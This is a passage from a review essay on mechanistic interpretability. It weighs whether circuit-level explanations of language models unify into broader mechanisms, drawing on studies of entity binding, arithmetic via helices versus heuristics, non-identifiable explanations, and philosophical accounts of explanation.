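Searches on single relations returned different sets of heads, but many of the same heads recurred. On average, about 33 of a relation's 80 heads were also in the global set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 global heads appeared in at least one relation's set. This is less striking, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of the global heads.

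Heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in its family, and worst on other families. Zheng and Shi removed the global, family-specific and relation-specific parts separately and together. Removing the global part had the largest effect, and the other two each added about a third to two-fifths as much. The claim that each relation has its own mechanism was therefore too narrow, but a unified account still needs the family-specific and relation-specific parts.

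Removing the global heads found by the broader search also did less damage than removing the sets found for single relations. Without the global heads, the model was still almost as good at completing other relations when there was no distraction. One explanation is that a search on a single relation also picks up heads that the model needs to answer questions about that relation. These heads would look like a specialised part of entrainment even though they serve another function.

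But a recovery above 1 means that removing the heads pushed the model further from the distracting answer than it was without the distraction, so the heads must do more than produce the error. As Zheng and Shi acknowledge, ablation identifies which heads matter but not what algorithm they carry out. The common core is good evidence for a shared cause, but nobody has yet described what it computes.

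### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even if a unified account passes every test, other explanations may pass them too, as Méloux and colleagues found in small networks. They call such explanations non-identifiable, a statistical term for a quantity that the data do not narrow to one value.

One network computed XOR, a function with only four possible inputs, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. A search found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

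Méloux and colleagues found multiple explanations even when they started with the algorithm. They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one either. A language model learns a huge variety of tasks, so it may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody can enumerate them to check.

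Part of the problem is that researchers count mechanisms differently. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in a network as two explanations, whereas the researchers who compared copying circuits in Pythia treat different sets of connections as one mechanism if they transfer. On that looser view, the 85 circuits do not prevent unification, but the two algorithms do, because they are conflicting accounts of what the network computes. Even perfect scores for both would not show which is right.

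To support a claim of unification, researchers need more than a broad account that fits every case. They should also look for a rival broad account that fits equally well, and then for an intervention where the two predict different results. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring researchers to justify each component an explanation leaves out. They also note that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network.

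### Comparing explanations without writing them down

It may be easier to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm than to establish which algorithm a network uses. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call this the problem of interpretive equivalence. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

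Nobody can list all such networks, so Sun and Toneva approximate the test with an algorithm called Congruity:

1. Take two models and make a variant of each by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should not affect how the model solves the task.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can convert one model's internal representations into another's.
3. Check whether each original model is closer to its own variant than to the other original model.
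4. Repeat many times. If the models use the same algorithm, a model should be closer to its own variant only about half the time.

The score is 1 if exactly half of the comparisons favour the model's own variant, and 0 if all of them do. If 12 out of 20 do, the score is 0.8.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, built them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each. Four sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored highly. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity, which suits cases like entrainment better than a yes-or-no answer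 would.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI. Earlier work had found that the two families use different circuits for this task, while models of different sizes within a family use much the same one. The average scores were consistent with this, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But two of the Pythia models scored higher than expected with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

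Models in one family also share their training data and much of their design, which could make their representations similar even if they use different algorithms. The IOI comparison cannot separate these effects from those of a shared algorithm. In a comparison of tasks within GPT-2, identifying parts of speech had a similarity score of 0.48 with predicting the next token in ordinary text, and higher scores with predicting closing brackets and the punctuation that ends a sentence. Without a score for a clearly unrelated task, it is also hard to tell how much similarity 0.48 represents.

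Congruity still has some of the earlier problems, because the choice of which components may be changed depends on a circuit. If ACDC returned a different circuit for another set of prompts, the variants would be different too. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison with several circuits for the same model and task. If the verdict of equivalence changed with the circuit, it would be poor support for unification.

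## When do rival accounts turn out to be several mechanisms working together?

A search for circuits can also return one circuit when the model uses two mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, each of two tasks had a circuit that did not explain the model's behaviour on the other task. But a circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks was about as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit, because it combined components of both. A circuit that scores well overall may therefore still need to be split into separate mechanisms.

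### Recalling which item goes with which

After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model can answer "Who loves pie?", so it must connect the items in each group. Researchers call this entity binding. The prevailing account was that the model uses position, identifying "pie" as part of the second group and retrieving the person from that group. The best evidence for this account came from prompts with only two or three groups.

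*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used up to 20 groups and proposed two further mechanisms. The lexical mechanism identifies the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer word.

All three give the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by activation patching. They saved the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into a run on another:

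- Source: the pairs, in order, are Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam and Tim–tea, and the question is what Ann loves.
- Target: the pairs, in order, are Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie and Tim–tea, and the question is what Tim loves.

| Mechanism | What the patched vector specifies | Answer on the target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group with "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
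| None, if the patch has no effect | – | tea |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea" because "tea" comes later. The model therefore cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea", so an earlier step has to supply a pointer to "Tim".

However, the patched vector might have contained the answer itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the target prompt. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model output "cod", but patching one layer later did. The vector apparently held a pointer at first, which had nothing to refer to in the target prompt, and held the answer only at the next layer.

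With 20 groups of three items each, position almost entirely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers when the patched vector specified the first or last group. When it specified a middle group, position accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from nearby groups, so the positional signal seems to become less precise in the middle. The lexical mechanism then helped most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism helped most when it was the first.

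Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the group selected. They fitted the formula on 70% of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and used held-out combinations to compare its predictions with the model's probabilities. A similarity of 1 means that the two distributions are identical:

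| Terms in the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional term only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional term only, as one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

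Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the gap between the full formula, at 0.95 on average, and the prevailing account, at 0.44. That comparison somewhat understates how well a positional account can do, because much of the gap disappears once position can be approximate. The rest of the gap is still good evidence for the other two mechanisms, especially since their importance changes with the answer's place in the group, as expected from backward attention.

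The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but the mixture can change with the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

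### Addition by rotation or by rules of thumb

In entity binding, one team added two mechanisms to an existing account and tested all three together. For arithmetic, two teams studied much the same models but published different accounts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models add with a version of the clock algorithm known from small networks trained on modular addition. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number a as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

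vector for a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a fitted matrix, and T is the period after which a circle repeats. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even. In GPT-J, the proposed steps are:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
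3. Later MLPs convert this helix into logits for the answer.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched a number's vector from one sum into another and measured how much the logit of the first sum's answer rose. The real vector raised it by 8.34, the fitted helix by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions by 6.13.

This is better evidence about how the model represents numbers than about how it adds them. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation in step 2, and small networks can produce the same circle by averaging two points and doubling the angle. They acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

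*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) offers the rival account, arguing that models use a "bag of heuristics" to do arithmetic. When Llama 3 8B is given "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number or a particular pattern of digits. Each neuron has a small effect, but enough of them raise the logit of 158, the correct answer, to make it the highest.

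About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of these to at least one type of heuristic, although they had defined the types by looking at neurons. On prompts where a heuristic should apply, removing every neuron of that type lowered accuracy from 95% to 66% on average. The loss was generally smaller on other prompts.

They also examined the model's mistakes. Slightly more neurons were relevant to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, so the mistakes don't seem to come from too few heuristics applying. But on the sums it got wrong, the relevant neurons together raised the right answer's logit less.

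The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 4 is a heuristic by Nikankin and colleagues' definition, but it could also be responding to the helix's circle with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues considered such periodic features only part of the mechanism, because many neurons respond to other patterns. The accounts therefore conflict only if those other neurons do something the helix cannot explain.

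### Ordinary addition for months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026) that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does the same for weekdays and hours. The model represents the months in a circle, so a special circuit for months could have moved six places around that circle, which would be addition modulo 12.

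Patching worked in both directions. Inserting the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", and its accuracy on such swaps was close to its normal accuracy on months. Patching from the August question into an ordinary sum tended to make the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they gave different numbers after patching. A circuit working modulo 12 could not have distinguished them.

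Most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to addition came from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The neurons that matter for months and those that matter for weekdays are both subsets of these 28.

The 28 neurons also help connect the rival accounts. Each responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. Two of them respond to whether the sum is odd or even. On their own, these two look like simple heuristics, and removing them shifts probability to neighbouring answers, such as from February to January or March. But the outputs of the neurons for each period add up to a vector that points to the right place on that period's circle. At least in this layer, some of the heuristics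 seem to be parts of one calculation.

This case favours unification because one addition mechanism serves four tasks and replaces the special circuits that the circles of months and weekdays had suggested. But researchers have established this mechanism only in Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody has explained how the model converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers by changing the periodic features, but only by making them ten times as large as normal, so other features probably contribute.

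### Does the same explanation hold across models and tasks?

Periodic patterns in a model's number vectors are weak evidence that it adds by rotation. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, in older word vectors, and even in how often each number occurs in text. Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM's vectors had a stronger peak at period 10, but a simple classifier could not recover a number's last digit from them any better than chance. The classifier scored 85 on the transformer's vectors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fu and colleagues proved that a peak is necessary for recovering the digit this way but does not guarantee it, because other variation can outweigh the periodic signal.

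The results of causal tests also differ between models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control the answers to sums. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping only the 11 directions closest to the periodic features recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, the corresponding 11 recovered about 23%, and the other 11 about 7%. Since the full effect required both sets, the periodic directions in Gemma do not seem to be a separate mechanism that produces a quarter of the effect. Llama writes a number such as 52 as one token while Gemma writes it digit by digit, which may explain some of the difference.

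The heuristics account has also gained some support. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared how three Llama models handle arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Many of the same neurons were important in all three formats. When Llama 3 8B answered a problem correctly in code or words but not in symbols, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run corrected over 97% of the additions and subtractions. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

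This shows that the formats share components, but not that they share every step. The copied activations came from late layers and from the same sum, so they may already have contained the answer. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three formats, although their categories often overlapped. Naganna and colleagues therefore have better evidence that the formats share neurons than that each neuron does the same job in every format.

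There is clearer evidence that language models use rules of thumb when they compare quantities. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found that two cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained models' preferences better than converting both quantities to the same unit. When a model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, the first cue favours 110 cm and the second favours 1.2 m.

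The difference was greatest for close comparisons, where one length was at most about 1.6 times the other. On these, the two cues explained 76% of the variance in Qwen3-4B's preferences, while the true difference in length explained 2%. The exact differences between the numbers and between the units explained only 6%, so the model seems to rely on which number and which unit is larger, not by how much. Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a cue that would sometimes give the wrong answer if used alone. Their result supports Nikankin and colleagues' general idea, but it concerns a different task and does not identify individual neurons as heuristics.

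The dispute over addition has therefore narrowed but is not settled. Rotation and heuristics partly describe the same neurons in Llama, but rotation explains much less in Gemma 4, and nobody has yet described the rest of that model's mechanism.

### When unreliable components outweigh reliable ones

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied a case in which a model contains a good solution but still gives the wrong answer. Seven models had to complete code such as "print(str(str(123", which needs three closing parentheses. They had to choose between separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses. All seven were always correct when the code needed one or two, but the GPT-2 models were never correct when it needed four.

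Rai and colleagues used the logit lens to check which of the four tokens each attention head and MLP neuron favoured. In CodeLlama-7B, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate on one version of the task, six on two versions, and only one on all four. That head, 30.0, was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96%. The head attended mainly to the first function name whose bracket was still open.

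Rai and colleagues call components that work on several versions of the task "sound mechanisms" and the others "faulty mechanisms". They argue that errors occur when the faulty mechanisms outweigh the sound ones. Many components raise the logits of wrong tokens along with the right one. For example, one neuron in CodeLlama raises the logits of the tokens for three and four parentheses together.

To test this, Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised accuracy with three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Accuracy with one and two stayed almost perfect, so the intervention did not simply make the model produce more parentheses. The intervention failed for GPT-2 Small with four parentheses, and they could not explain why.

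The evidence that useful heads were already present is strong, but calling the unreliable components a "faulty mechanism" may be premature. The logit lens measures what a component adds directly to the logits, not the algorithm behind it. GPT-2 Small's negative name movers also looked faulty until researchers examined them on ordinary text and found copy suppression. Some of the unreliable components in the parentheses task could likewise serve a useful general function that interferes with this task.

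### Several mechanisms, or one not yet recognised?

If two mechanisms are separate, removing each should cause a different kind of failure. In Llama-2-7B, the route for copying tokens and the route for copying whole words meet this standard, because either can fail while the other still works. The case for three binding mechanisms is weaker in this respect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' table shows the effect of removing terms from a formula, and comparable ablations of all three mechanisms in the network would be more direct evidence.

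Finding different components is not enough to show that there are different mechanisms. In Pythia-6.9B, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and strengthening either set raised accuracy on the parentheses task to about 100%. The two sets could be two mechanisms or two copies of the same one. To tell which, researchers would need inputs on which one set fails and the other does not.

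Failures can also come from different stages of the same mechanism. When Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered questions about months, patching its internal state into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total in 63% of cases. For instance, it had computed 30 for "twenty months after October" but had not converted it to the right month. Such errors can be explained without a second method of addition. The binding mechanisms, by contrast, are alternative ways to complete the same step, and each has its own weakness. The positional mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of a list, while the lexical mechanism cannot work when the answer comes before the word in the question.

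A mixture should also predict new cases better than the best version of each single account. Extra terms make a formula more flexible, so researchers need to check what each one contributes. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) combined three mechanisms to predict whether models would choose "he", "she" or "they", with similarities of 0.915 to 0.995. But it concluded that the models relied mainly on two of them, so the high similarities did not mean that all three were important.

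Failed transfer can also wrongly suggest separate mechanisms. Juan and colleagues compared sums that Gemma 4 read as text with sums it read in images. When they used the directions found for one format to change answers in the other, they recovered only 53.2% of the normal effect for the same operation. Recovery rose to 91.4% when they rotated and rescaled the changes to match the other format, while a random rotation failed. Gemma 4 apparently arranges numbers in much the same way for both formats, but along different directions. This is evidence for a shared representation, though not necessarily for a shared way of calculating the answer.

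A similar intervention could help settle the dispute over addition in Llama. Researchers could change the circles with long periods, such as 50 and 100, to encode a different sum, and observe the neurons that respond to ranges of results. If those neurons depend on the circles, their activity should shift to match the new range. If their activity still matches the old range, the model probably has a second source of information about the size of the answer.

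## What level of abstraction should an explanation aim for?

Some disagreements about mechanisms are partly about how much detail an explanation should include. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron that responds to odd sums looks like a rule of thumb when examined alone, but like part of a larger calculation when examined with 27 others. Both descriptions can be true. The history of the field seems to support the broader description, but the argument for it has some gaps.

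### The argument from past unifications

The argument goes like this:

1. Narrow accounts have often turned out to be instances of broader ones.
2. Broader accounts predict more than narrow ones.
3. Researchers should therefore aim for broader accounts from the start.

Some cases support the claim that broader explanations often include narrower ones. Copy suppression explains the behavior that two separate labels described in head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, and ordinary addition explains calculations with months and weekdays, for which researchers might have expected special circuits. But function vectors replaced induction heads as the explanation for few-shot accuracy without including them as a special case, and an account with three mechanisms replaced the positional account of entity binding.

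Counting such cases would not give a reliable success rate, because a successful unification makes a better paper than a failed one. Suppose researchers attempt 50 unifications and five succeed. If they publish all five successes but only two of the failures, the success rate in the literature is 71%, while the true rate is 10%. The count may also be biased in the other direction, because a circuit that belongs to a broader mechanism will still appear narrow in the literature if nobody tries to generalise it.

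A broader explanation predicts more only if it stays specific. The claim that GPT-2 continues text plausibly applies to every prompt but barely narrows down the next word. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit applies to very few prompts, but given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". It also predicts that the model will switch to "John" when researchers swap the outputs of four heads.

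The conclusion would not follow even if both claims were true, because a "broader" account may either cover more inputs or leave out more detail. The copy suppression case supports only accounts that are broader in the first sense. McDougall and colleagues found their general rule by examining one head's weights closely and testing it on ordinary text, not by starting with a general theory of suppression.

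### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) illustrates the idea with Marr's example of bird flight. One explanation uses the principles of aerodynamics to say why birds can fly, and another describes how feathers, muscles and bones work together. For a network that does modular addition, the three levels would be:

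- Computational: the network outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by n.
- Algorithmic: it represents the numbers as points on circles and combines their angles.
- Implementation: particular weights, neurons and attention heads carry out these steps.

Explanations at different levels can be compatible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats accounts of single neurons, circuits and populations of neurons as descriptions of the same computation at different scales.

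But evidence for an explanation at one level may not show what happens at another. *Whither symbols* argues that people may behave as if they followed symbolic rules because those rules correctly describe the problem they are solving, even if the underlying mechanism is more like a neural network. Similarly, we cannot tell from a network's perfect accuracy on modular addition whether it uses the clock, the pizza or a memorised table.

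Marr's scheme also leaves open how abstract an algorithm should be. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks, of which Adam is a more specific version and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. Most of the disputes about circuits likewise concern different degrees of detail within Marr's algorithmic level. For example, the clock, the pizza and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem that covers them are all algorithms.

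### Is unifying the same as explaining?

Some philosophers hold that unification makes an explanation good. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we must accept without explanation. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules explains several gas laws that would otherwise be separate facts. In 1989, Philip Kitcher proposed that a good explanation belongs to a system that derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible.

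The standard objection to treating explanation as unification is that a derivation can unify facts without identifying causes. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Kitcher replied that we can already derive the heights of objects from how they came to be, so adding arguments from shadows would give us more patterns of argument but no new conclusions. Critics answer that the shadow fails to explain the height simply because it does not cause the height.

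Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, draw a related contrast between explaining an event by a general law and explaining it by a mechanism. A mechanism consists of parts whose organised interactions produce the event, so knowing it helps people control what happens. Neuroscientists describe mechanisms at several levels, from proteins to memory, so a mechanistic explanation need not be limited to the smallest parts.

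Unified accounts of attention heads differ in whether they identify a shared cause. Copy suppression does, because the same head lowers the logit of "Mary" in the IOI task and of the expected token in a repeated sequence. The template "match, then carry the successor" also covers many tasks, but often through separate heads. In Llama-2-7B, removing the heads that copy tokens leaves translation almost intact. The template may describe a design that training tends to produce, but the heads that share it are not a common cause of the behaviours.

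### Scoring accuracy against simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a framework for choosing between explanations of neural networks. To be valid, an explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real things inside it, give a causal chain and make testable predictions. They then compare valid explanations on "explanatory virtues" taken from the philosophy of science. They consider simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary the most important. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change would make it less accurate or more complicated. Fuzzy induction is easy to vary because its supporters can adjust what counts as a resemblance.

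A simple explanation could be one that mentions few components, takes few bits to describe, or can be produced by a short program. These criteria can rank explanations differently. For example, an explanation with one complicated component has fewer components than an explanation with three simple ones, but it may take longer to describe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure unification by how much an explanation connects different observations:

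unification = average of log [P(x₁, …, xₙ) / (P(x₁) · … · P(xₙ))]

P is the probability of an observation or a set of observations under the explanation, and the average is over the observations that might occur. Suppose an explanation implies that a head opposes copying either in both of two tasks or in neither, with equal probability. The effect then has a 50% chance of appearing in each task, so if the tasks were unrelated, it would have a 25% chance of appearing in both. Under the explanation, that chance is 50%, twice as high, and the explanation's unification score is one bit.

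Under the formula, an explanation that predicts both effects with certainty scores zero, because all the probabilities are 1. The score measures how much information one observation gives about another, not how many observations the explanation covers, so it is a poor measure of scope on its own.

By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations as accurate and testable but poor at unification, since researchers usually study each circuit separately. They cite induction heads as a counterexample because models seem to reuse them for many tasks. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations weaken that example for few-shot learning in larger models.

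Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest plotting explanations by accuracy and simplicity. One explanation is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Otherwise, there is a trade-off. Wu and colleagues' proofs for networks trained on S5 show this trade-off, if we take a proof's running time as a rough measure of its complexity. Running every input guaranteed higher accuracy, but the ρ-set proof was faster.

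*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) offers a way to choose a level of abstraction. It adds the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections the explanation would need to match the model. Instead of minimising this total, the user decides how much error is acceptable and then looks for the simplest explanation within that limit. The error can be measured on only the inputs that matter to the user, but the explanation must describe each component well enough to reconstruct what it does, which rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function".

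### Two ways to gain scope

Copy suppression and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem both cover more than the accounts before them, but they gained this scope in different ways:

| | Copy suppression | Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower accounts | Negative name movers, anti-induction heads | The clock, the pizza |
| What it adds | The same head's behaviour on ordinary text | Networks with different architectures and depths |
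| Detail it keeps | How the head's weights affect particular tokens | Waves that peak at the right answer |
| Detail it drops | Little that the earlier labels included | How the network produces each wave |
| New prediction | The head will also suppress copied words that are wrong | The number of frequencies needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus |

Copy suppression is a better explanation of head 10.7 than the earlier labels because it replaces two descriptions with one rule that covers more of what the head does. The more general rule loses no detail, because the earlier labels had described the head's effects on two tasks without explaining them.

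The general account of modular addition covers far more networks than the clock and pizza formulas do, but it loses some of their predictions. More abstraction can sometimes produce new predictions too. Leaving out how each wave arises helped McCracken and colleagues make a prediction for networks of many sizes.

### When an algorithm fits any network

The more abstract an algorithm is, the harder it is to say where a network carries it out. In causal abstraction, researchers use an alignment map to locate the activations to swap. This function picks out the part of the activations that represents each of the algorithm's variables. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but a network could also store information non-linearly.

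Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes meaningless if any reversible map is allowed. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps
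- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, a perfect map exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. Roughly speaking, the activations always identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the right answer and set the activations to make the network produce it. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for IOI that checks the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on activation swaps even in models with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The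 accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress.

Researchers who use only linear maps may miss real mechanisms, but if they allow any map, they can find mechanisms that are not there. One remedy would be to count the map as part of the explanation, so that an algorithm that needs an eight-layer network to fit the model would no longer look simple. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

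Testing maps on new inputs may be more useful. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for the chosen inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn that map from a sample or apply it to other inputs.

Geiger and colleagues centre their reply on this. They compare the theorem to older arguments in philosophy that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They accept that a network may carry out every algorithm in this minimal sense, but deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs, and perhaps after further training. For instance, if a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation, explaining this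 ability by "sameness" implies that the child can also do it with arrows.

Restricting the maps to linear ones may not be enough either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a model's activations. One direction might distinguish "man" from "woman", and the other might push the model towards "is" or "are". Joining them can make it seem that the model uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, though a competent model of English would not do this.

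They found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. One map appeared to isolate a two-dimensional variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, and changing that variable moved the answer by 10. But removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally use them, though not proof, because self-repair could have hidden part of the effect. The result also shows why researchers should check that a mechanism is necessary, not only that they can use it to control the output.

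### Formal limits on short explanations

Other work asks how short an explanation can be before it has to contain errors. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) includes a proof that any explanation simpler than the model, measured by the shortest program that reproduces it, must be wrong somewhere. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend this idea to models with random outputs. They proved that, apart from small terms,

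model's average surprise at the right answer + length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answer

Surprise is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, and the complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. If the answers have an average complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's average surprise is 200 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 800 bits. An explanation of a good model on a complex task therefore cannot be both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only what matters for the application.

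This restriction is weaker than it may sound, because the 800 bits in the example are only about 100 characters of plain text. The limit applies only to explanations of everything a model does, so a short account of one behaviour could still be exact. It also does not determine which details researchers should leave out.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) sets a different kind of limit, on explanations that use sparse autoencoders or transcoders. Researchers train these networks to imitate part of a model using features that are easier to label. An explanation based on these features is reliable only if the imitation matches the model. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that abstract explanations are impossible.

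Ladner and Althoff looked for paraphrases that changed the 20 most active features as much as possible. With a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the old and new features to 0.37, where 1 means identical. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.13. The overlap was higher for Gemma 2 2B, at 0.78 and 0.54. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's predicted next token changed after 21% of the single-word replacements.

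They also calculated guaranteed upper limits on the difference between the imitation and the model for all inputs near a given sentence. Later layers of GPT-2 had larger errors. A training method designed for this test lowered the upper limit by about 90% in one layer, but only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay the same. These guarantees cover one layer at a time, so they do not yet show how errors build up through a whole model.

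### What the details are useful for

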